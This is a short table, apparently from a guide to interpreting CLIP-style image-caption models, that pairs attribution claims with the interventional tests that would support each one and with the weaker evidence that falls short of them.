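| "This feature caused this prediction" | Give the feature the value it has on a matched picture without the property, rerun the model, and see whether the preferred caption changes. Compare with equally active features | High activation, or a gradient score without a rerun |
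| "The score depends on this region" | Fill the region with realistic content and compare the drop with that for other regions of the same size | A map that fits the object's outline |
| "This word matched this region" | Check that s(w, r) − s(w, 0) − s(0, r) + s(0, 0) is positive | Separate maps for the picture and the caption |
| "Slightly more of this feature would raise the score" | Make the small change, or take the gradient | Positive integrated gradients or conductance |
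| "CLIP models work this way" | Repeat the test on separately trained models | Several methods agreeing on one model |
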